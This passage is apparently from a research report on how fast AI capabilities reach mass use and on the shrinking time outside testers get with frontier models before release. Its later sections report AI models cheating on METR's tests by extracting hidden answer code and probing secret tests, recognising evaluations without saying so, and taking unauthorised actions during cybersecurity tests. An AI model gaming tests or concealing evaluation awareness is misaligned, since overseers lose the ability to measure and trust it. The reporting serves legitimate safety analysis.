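Including only capabilities that reached mass use creates a second bias, which makes lags appear to fall over time. A robot at Berkeley folded a pile of towels in 2010, but such robots are still nowhere near ten million users, so laundry is not in the table. The bias is stronger for recent capabilities because the slower ones have had less time to reach mass use. Suppose lags had always been spread evenly between zero and ten years. Every capability first shown in 2014 would have reached mass use by now, after five years on average. Of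 those first shown in late 2024, only the ones with lags of about two years or less would have done so, after one year on average. A list of capabilities that reached mass use would then show average lags falling by four years in a decade, even though nothing had changed. Agents, first shown in October 2024, took 24 months, which is close to the longest lag they could have had and still be in the table.

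### Why products now follow demonstrations so closely

One reason is that a single model now does many jobs. Google Translate supported more than 10,000 language pairs in 2016, and its engineers introduced the neural system a few pairs at a time, starting with one. WaveNet needed recordings of each speaker, from 9 to 65 hours for each of the four voices in the launch announcement. By contrast, once OpenAI had a general model and a chat window, it could add reasoning as another menu option. Since September, it has changed the models behind Dots without launching a new product. It first sent some tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Meta reported that people used Muse more, and stayed with it longer, when it ran on the newer model Muse Wonder.

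This convenience makes testing harder, because the product testers examined in September may behave differently in November under the same name. A general model also doesn't guarantee a quick product. The first version of computer use needed little extra packaging, but agents then took almost two years to become good enough for ordinary people.

Companies have also become slower to publish, which can make a lag look shorter than it is. The 2014 translation paper was public, and Baidu released a product before Google did. In September 2016 Google released its paper and its product on the same day. *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet* by van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin (2017) shows that the paper on the fast version of WaveNet came out seven weeks after Google Assistant started using it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, training data and training method.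 Two years later the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead.

News reports reveal part of the hidden wait for o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI staff were working on a system called Q*, and later that the company had renamed the project Strawberry. OpenAI released the result, o1-preview, ten months after the first report. Counting from that report, the wait for mass use was at least 14 months, about the same as for WaveNet. DeepSeek, by contrast, published both R1's weights and an account of how it had trained the model, so keeping such work secret is a company's choice.

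Secrecy doesn't give a company's own testers any less time, and may give them more, but it puts outside researchers at a disadvantage. After the 2014 paper, they had at least eight months to think about neural translation before anyone could use it, whereas before o1's release they had only a few news stories to go on.

AI-written code should shorten the wait between first demonstration and mass use, but by a smaller factor than it speeds up coding. If coding takes up 8 months of a 24-month wait and AI makes it ten times faster, the wait falls only to about 17 months, because experiments, training runs and decisions take as long as before.

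WaveNet's engineers spent their year finding a different way to generate sound, and typing was surely a small part of that work. AI can also help with this kind of research, which could save much more time than faster typing. Five of the six cases had reached mass use by January 2025, which was too early to show much of this effect.

The effect of competition on AI releases is hard to measure. Forlini's *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026) presents Dots as an answer to Muse. Three weeks is too short to build such a product, but Muse may have affected when OpenAI announced Dots and how soon it lowered the price. R1 provides clearer evidence. After R1 came out, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI had already promised o3-mini for around the end of January, however, so R1 probably did not change that date. Three days after R1's release, Altman announced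 that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini as well. In this case, competition probably did more to widen access than to speed up the release.

### What gets a product to ten million people

Translation and speech spread quickly because Google ran the models on its own computers and already had the users. On the day Google switched to neural translation, people who pasted Chinese text into the same box as before got a better English sentence without installing anything. Google had both advantages in 2016, although many histories of AI adoption treat them as recent. Delivery from a company's servers therefore explains why AI spreads faster than tractors did, but it explains little of any acceleration since WaveNet.

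A large existing audience helps most when the new model replaces something people already use. Muse took six weeks to reach ten million people, under 0.3 percent of the 3.64 billion who use Meta's apps each day, even though it works inside one of the biggest of those apps. This is partly because Muse was available in only two countries, and partly because each person had to decide to set up an agent, and then whether to let it read their email or spend their money. Meta's text-posting app Threads, which required much less of people and let them bring their Instagram accounts with them, had 100 million sign-ups within five days in 2023. If Meta ever switches Muse on for everyone in WhatsApp, those first six weeks will not be a useful guide to how fast its use grows.

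Falling costs shorten both intervals. A company can sell a model only once it is cheap enough to run, and can give it away only once it is cheaper still. OpenAI's Adam Fry told Fortune in early November that bringing Dots to most people would take a breakthrough in efficiency, and a month later OpenAI said it had made one. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

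That is fast even for AI, where a sevenfold reduction takes nine months at the average rate Stewart reported. But such cost cuts are not new. DeepMind made WaveNet 1,000 times faster in a year, which would take more than two and a half years at the average rate for today's models.

A rich company can expand an AI product before the cost of running it falls. Meta told investors that Muse takes a great deal of computing to run and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until then, Meta's advertising business will pay for the growth, so Muse can reach mass use before it makes money. A startup with the same agent would have to charge more or grow more slowly.

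A shortage of computing power could still limit how widely agents are used. One estimate in Stewart's summary is that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost two billion on cheaper ones. Most people don't need an agent running all day, so the number of users could be considerably higher. Companies that want a billion users still have a strong reason to send routine work to cheaper models, as OpenAI has begun to do with Dots. Safety tests on the flagship model then cover only part of what those users get, so the cheaper models need their own tests.

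## Where AI still spreads slowly, and which risks that reduces

Translation, image generation and chatbots reached ten million people through apps that anyone could open. AI has spread much more slowly in hospitals, in courts and on public roads, where a mistake can kill someone or put them in prison. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to continue, and argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that it gives society decades to adapt. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs with electricity and the internet rather than in a class of its own. They explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

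### From invention to diffusion

They start by separating several kinds of progress. Invention produces a new method or a more capable model, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation) and law firms taking up the tool in large numbers (diffusion).

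Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at, rather than the harder parts of a lawyer's job. In slides on the argument, Narayanan measures models with benchmarks, products with trials of how much they help people, early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic statistics.

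Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is the main limit on how quickly AI spreads in high-stakes uses. They had earlier listed about 50 kinds of software that institutions use to make decisions about people by predicting behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most used decades-old statistical methods with a small number of hand-picked factors, and none used transformers.

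Safety may not be the only reason AI spreads slowly in some places. A court with records of a few thousand past cases, and a dozen facts about each, might gain little from a bigger model.

Their main example of what can go wrong is a tool built by Epic, a medical-records software company, to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicts sepsis very well in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect it, but it is useless as a warning because the doctor who wrote the prescription already suspects sepsis.

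This example also shows that hospitals don't always adopt AI slowly, though they have good reason to. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers published those results in 2021.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be the main limit on AI's spread outside high-stakes work, for the same reasons that factories took decades to profit from electricity. They cite an estimate that US workers used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours in August 2024. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI product has to learn it on the job, one sector or even one firm at a time.

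They conclude from this that regulators can deal with AI sector by sector as it arrives. They admit that this would fail if adoption outpaced regulators' ability to step in, but in 2025 they knew of no consequential task where that had happened. The conclusion also depends on their view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development.

### Medicine, and the 2026 update

According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems that match doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, physician training and integration into clinical work. Coding assistants, by contrast, became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release.

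The three to five years give useful time for safety work only when a product has to go through the process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some algorithms that diagnose or treat disease, but Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that its authority does not cover administrative software, wellness apps or many of the systems that advise clinicians. Even when a product does go through a trial, it can change before the trial ends. A hospital might update a sepsis algorithm weekly, and a generative model can change daily.

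Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organisation, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve.

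However, Kapoor and colleagues now want people to go beyond identifying bottlenecks. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials hold the drugs back, they ask whether testing could be faster too, perhaps with more of it done in computer simulations. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. This complicates the original argument, because removing bottlenecks would bring the benefits sooner but leave less time to find faults. They propose to make up for this with resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

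### Driverless cars, from the desert to the robotaxi

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of slow diffusion. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best vehicle covered 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014). Nineteen months later, five teams completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford's car won in just under seven hours (DARPA, *Grand Challenge*). Another fifteen years passed before the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel.

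| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | All 15 finalists fail to finish DARPA's first desert race |
| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish the second race |
| November 2007 | Driverless cars complete a course with traffic on a closed air force base |
| January 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| March 2018 | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
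| October 2023 | California suspends the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars drags a pedestrian |
| June 2026 | Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week with 3,871 cars |
| September 2026 | Waymo opens in three more cities, making 14 |

The 2007 race is the fairest starting point because the cars had to deal with other traffic. Release came almost 13 years later, compared with 18 months at most for the six capabilities in the previous section. Waymo may not have reached mass use yet. Its 500,000 weekly rides would serve only two million people a week even if each carried four different passengers, though more people will have tried it at least once.

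Self-driving cars were delayed partly because there are so many unusual situations on the road, according to a Prospect article on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A car that handles 99 percent of junctions correctly can look impressive in a video but would crash within a day.

The other cause was the difficulty of collecting evidence safely. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours, which was possible because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last without endangering people.

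A rough calculation shows how long this can take. There are about 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that driverless cars are no deadlier than the average, a company would therefore need

3 ÷ (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

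without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 11 years. Waymo's whole fleet had driven about 200 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can compare those much sooner, but it still needs many millions of miles.

Accidents permanently set back some companies. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis about a year after the suspension. Narayanan and Kapoor think the more cautious Waymo won partly because it was safer, and that regulators' power to revoke licences restrained companies. This worked because crashes are easy to see and to trace to a company.

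Waymo expanded much faster once it had its evidence. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the same time (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

Waymo still has to buy, charge and clean every car. It provided a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, but Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. The experts that Bengio and colleagues cite expect deployment of driverless vehicles to be limited even in 2030.

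The pace of deployment before approval is therefore a poor predictor of the pace afterward. A regulator who watched Waymo spend a decade in a few places might reasonably have expected the next ten cities to take another decade.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Some forecasters think all these precedents will stop applying once AI becomes capable enough. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) summarise the dispute for the policy research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

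People who expect rapid diffusion cite ChatGPT's early growth, but their main argument is that a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its own adoption. A steam engine could not redesign the factory around it. They also argue that competition between firms and countries would push organisations to let AI make these changes. Their opponents reply that getting approvals, settling liability, and constructing robots and buildings take time however capable the software is, and that workers and voters may resist.

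Sarma and colleagues call the evidence mixed. In one trial, experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than today's, were 19 percent slower but believed they had been 20 percent faster. A study of the Danish labour market found almost no effect from AI up to early 2024. People who believe in rapid diffusion would not be surprised by either result, because they expect the change to come with much more capable systems. The dispute may therefore be impossible to settle until such systems exist.

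Driverless cars offer some support for both sides. Since February 2026 Waymo has used a generative model to simulate situations that its cars rarely meet, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. AI is already helping with one of the two causes of the delay. But the simulations are only as realistic as the model that generates them, and Waymo still needs real-world driving to check them.

Hospitals and courts would probably show the same split. AI could prepare an application to the FDA in a day and clean up a hospital's records in a week, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years. How quickly AI spreads there also depends heavily on whether it can handle messy work with no clear right answer, which is most of the work of reorganising a hospital. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks whose results are easy to check.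 When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

Delays will most likely shrink unevenly, starting with those caused by paperwork and engineering. A safety plan that counts on the full three-to-five-year delay in medicine is therefore risky.

### Which risks wait for adoption

Slow adoption does most to reduce harms that can happen only after an institution has decided to use AI. Suppose a diagnostic tool has a fault that takes six months to notice. If five hospitals are using it, the fault exposes 1% as many patients as it would at 500 similar hospitals. The same is true of software that advises judges on bail. But if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, expanding their use slowly means deaths that they could have prevented.

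AI can also enter an institution without a formal decision. Although no court had adopted ChatGPT, two lawyers filed a brief in a New York court citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them in 2023.

No hospital or court stands between a consumer chatbot and the people it might harm. Stanford Medicine notes that a mental-health chatbot can reach millions of people without evidence that it is safe or accurate. If a fault harmed one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would harm 12,000 people in a week. Tests can miss such faults. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, for example, behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently had not expected people to have.

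Harm from a chatbot can also be much harder to trace than harm from a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers still dispute how much harm social media algorithms do, and that regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble social media more than transport.

Personal agents are a harder case for their argument. In 2025 they wrote that a system would have to succeed in less critical settings long before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. Yet Muse, an agent that can spend its users' money, reached ten million people in six weeks. A mistaken purchase is much less serious than a mistaken diagnosis, but people are handing purchasing decisions to agents faster than an employer or a hospital would.

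Deliberate misuse requires very little adoption. A criminal who wants to clone someone's voice and ask that person's parents for money needs only one working tool. Bengio and colleagues report that many such tools are cheap or free, require no technical skill and allow anonymous use. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Open-weight models make such misuse even harder to prevent.

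To stop criminals, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters and AI tools that find software flaws before attackers do, rather than on slow adoption. They prefer outside defences because a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. But slow adoption can make misuse worse, because many of these defences have to spread through the same slow organisations. A hospital that needs years to adopt a diagnostic tool may be just as slow to replace its old software, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

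Accidents inside an AI laboratory can happen before a model has any customers. Sarma and colleagues describe a future in which AI capabilities improve rapidly inside laboratories while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Some researchers find this particularly worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress until a company released something.

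## The time testers get before release

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Since late 2024, outside testers have typically had one to three weeks with a new frontier model, and in early 2026 one government institute had three working days. These periods are long enough for some tests but far too short for a trial of whether a model helps amateurs with dangerous laboratory work.

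### From months to days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one tester called this reckless. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

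The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, because the six months probably covers the whole testing effort, whereas the days reported in 2025 are what individual evaluators had. A developer's own staff can test every snapshot of a model from early in training, while outsiders can start only when the company gives them access. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 seven months before release, but its system card doesn't give the length of their access.

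*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures for outside testers only, taken from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only part of it, though METR's accounts confirm some entries. The last row in the table below comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

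| Release | Model | Outside tester | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks of testing, starting four weeks before release |
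| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AI Security Institute | None |

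Testing time had already dropped sharply by late 2024, and it has not fallen steadily since. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks, then fell back to two weeks. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models went from about a week to none within a year. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests shortly before Mythos 5.1, after models took unauthorised actions during them, and it said it was working to widen access to the model. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting days where they used to get weeks.

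Companies often don't publish the length of testing. The list has nothing for Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, and its only Google entry is "a number of weeks" for a model from early 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an account of joint testing by the US and British institutes, describes their access only as a "limited period". Companies that test for longer may be more likely to publish the length, in which case the true average is shorter than the published figures suggest.

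Even less information exists about the developers' own tests. Anthropic's staff first used Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, which gives a rough estimate of the testing time, but the company had been testing snapshots before that.

### Two weeks with one model

METR published a diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR got an early snapshot on November 4. The next day it got a version whose step-by-step reasoning it could read, and sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training had given the model any incentive to hide that reasoning. METR received a second snapshot on November 7 and the most important answers on November 10.

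On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second snapshot was the final one. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that snapshot and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later, on November 14.

METR could do this because it already had a set of 170 tasks with known human completion times. It could have the model attempt them all and fit a curve to the results. This gives METR's main measure, the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Staff also marked by hand the model's attempts at two programming projects that would take a person more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each.

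Lack of time also limited the testers' other work. METR tried two other *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, but could not run them on exactly the same tasks. It read the model's reasoning in only 81 attempts.

A short test is most likely to underestimate a model, because testers need time to find the tools and instructions that help it perform at its best. METR made this point about its o3 and o4-mini tests, which used only simple scaffolds. It said it expected higher scores with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

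### How long the tests take

The published cases support only rough estimates of how long each kind of test takes.

| Kind of test | Time needed once the model arrives | Fits in a week? | Fits in four weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Hours to days | Yes | Yes |
| Expert red-teaming | Days to months | Partly | Mostly |
| Long agent tasks | Two to three weeks | No | Yes, if the tasks already exist |
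| Trials with human volunteers | Three months or more | No | No |
| Repairs and retesting | Days for a bug, longer for retraining | Sometimes | Usually |

An automated benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that a program can mark. Running one is quick, and most of the staff time goes into getting the model to do its best. When METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent about one workday per model on this, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

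Red-teaming has no natural end, because testers can always try another trick. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. OpenAI's outside red-teamers worked on snapshots of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its release in May 2024. More than 70 experts at Microsoft spent several weeks on GPT-5, though Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and so not a neutral outsider.

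For long agent tasks, the slow part is building the test. By late 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. To measure such a model, testers need many tasks of about that length, and skilled people to do them for comparison. Having three people each do 100 tasks of 27 hours would take 8,100 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person, so testers need to start before the model arrives.

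Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, received a first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. The model was due for release on February 5. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, so it declined to give a formal assessment.

Repairs are the least documented part of the time before release. A software bug like the one in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may take a few days to fix. A fault in the model's behaviour takes longer, because the developer has to train the model further and repeat some of the tests.

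Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with EU law. Appendix 3.4 of the July 2025 text, as quoted by miclchen, gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate evaluation time for most serious risks and most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations published the same year, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

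This is guidance on what is adequate, and it doesn't guarantee outsiders a set period of access. The Code says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Of the models in the first table, only GPT-5 reached the figure. METR got its first snapshot on July 10, 2025, exactly 20 business days before release, but it shared preliminary results on August 1, so its main testing took less time.

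### An eight-month trial

Twenty business days would still be far too short for the most direct test of biological risk, which is to put amateurs in a laboratory and see whether a model helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes such a test, which ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models or only the internet on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic code.

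Only 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group finished the core set of tasks, or about four people against five, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, for example, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI clearly did not enable most amateurs to complete the core tasks, but the trial could not rule out that it more than doubled the chance of success on a given task.

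Companies had to decide on releases without this result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. When slack is negative, it is reasonable for a company to assume the worst, add safeguards, and use the slow test to find out later whether they were necessary. This works less well for an open-weight model because users can remove the safeguards.

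The trial began about eight months before its results came out in February 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over eight months, that gives

2^(8 ÷ 3.6) = 2^2.2 ≈ 4.7

If that pace held throughout, the best models could handle tasks nearly five times as long by the time anyone could read the results. The factor depends on the trend used. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days with its original tasks and 89 days with a revised set. Growth would be 6.7-fold with the 89-day doubling time and 2.2-fold with METR's older seven-month trend.

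None of these factors measures progress in biology. A model that can write software for five times as long isn't necessarily five times as useful to someone working in a laboratory, and laboratory skill may improve more slowly because so much of it is manual.

Scores on a particular test can rise much faster than time horizons do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. A trial that started with a March model and reported in November would have covered a system that could solve almost none of the puzzles, when a newer model could solve them all on the adapted setup.

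This delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a mid-2025 model had clearly helped the volunteers, its successors would probably help them too, but a finding that it did not help much is only weak evidence that a model two or three generations later won't.

Faster analysis and publication would help, but the laboratory work alone ran from June to August, roughly three times the Code's 20 business days. A permanent trial, with rooms and procedures kept ready and new volunteers recruited continuously, could start testing each new model within days and perhaps report in three or four months. Its results would arrive about one doubling late instead of two, but still well after release.

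### What more time would not fix

Some problems would remain even if every tester had six months, such as models cheating on the tests. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and staff confirmed that 14 involved cheating. Counting those 14 as successes raised the model's time horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

Seven months later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with that setup, which made the measurement nearly useless. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests METR used to mark its work.

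| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. METR's access was fairly good, since it had the final snapshot and a version without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's reasoning. But it lacked a set of long tasks that the model couldn't cheat on.

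A related problem is that once models solve nearly all the test tasks, the estimate depends on the few that remain and on statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older models.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, which Bengio and colleagues warn could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Testers can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this can miss cases of recognition. According to a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it.

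More realistic tests can be harder for models to recognise. In one set of coding tests built to resemble ordinary use, four models from 2025 did little better than chance when asked to tell the tests from real sessions. But making a test realistic takes work, and newer models may detect details that those four missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

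METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour and that the company was willing to share what it found. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

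### Access, money and goodwill

Access to the model itself varies. OpenAI has given at least one outside group versions with the safety filters off, or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Other testers get much less access. Axios found that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other teams and have a usage cap.

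A cap on how fast testers can use a model limits how much testing they can finish before release. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens, or word fragments, per attempt. One attempt at each of 170 tasks could therefore take up to 5.4 billion tokens. Under a hypothetical cap of a million tokens a minute, using that many would take almost four days, or more than a week if another team were using half the allowance. If testers had only a week, the company could give them the equivalent of a second week by doubling the cap.

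Money also limits testing, and the most realistic tests can be very expensive. An AI company asked EquiStamp, a testing firm, to build a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where the bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and a flaw loses its value for testing once its details are public.

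Testers are also short of staff. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it measures some models well after release and skips others because its capacity is limited. Longer testing windows wouldn't help a team that is still busy with the previous model.

Most outside testing also depends on the developer's goodwill. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models with downloadable weights, which METR could test without anyone's permission. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' good side, and that this leads to short testing windows and limited access.

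The same dependence affects what testers can publish. OpenAI supports outside assessors publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the company could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk based on non-public information. METR therefore asks the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

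METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is the best evidence that testers' main shortage is not always time. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers had an internal version of the report but not the wider access that later reviewers got. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

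Jurkovic and colleagues thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

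A longer wait before release would not have answered most of these objections. If the main reason to think a model is safe is its limited capability, that argument gets weaker with each new model, and the developer needs better evidence about what the model is trying to do.

Greater access can change what reviewers find. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check the reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this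 evidence could help other developers move faster.

So extra weeks would help most with work that testers know how to do but had to cut short or skip, such as METR's comparison of scaffolds or the experiments that Apollo would have had to develop. They would help least with finding out whether a model is hiding something, because testers lack both the access and a reliable method.

### Testing before the final model exists

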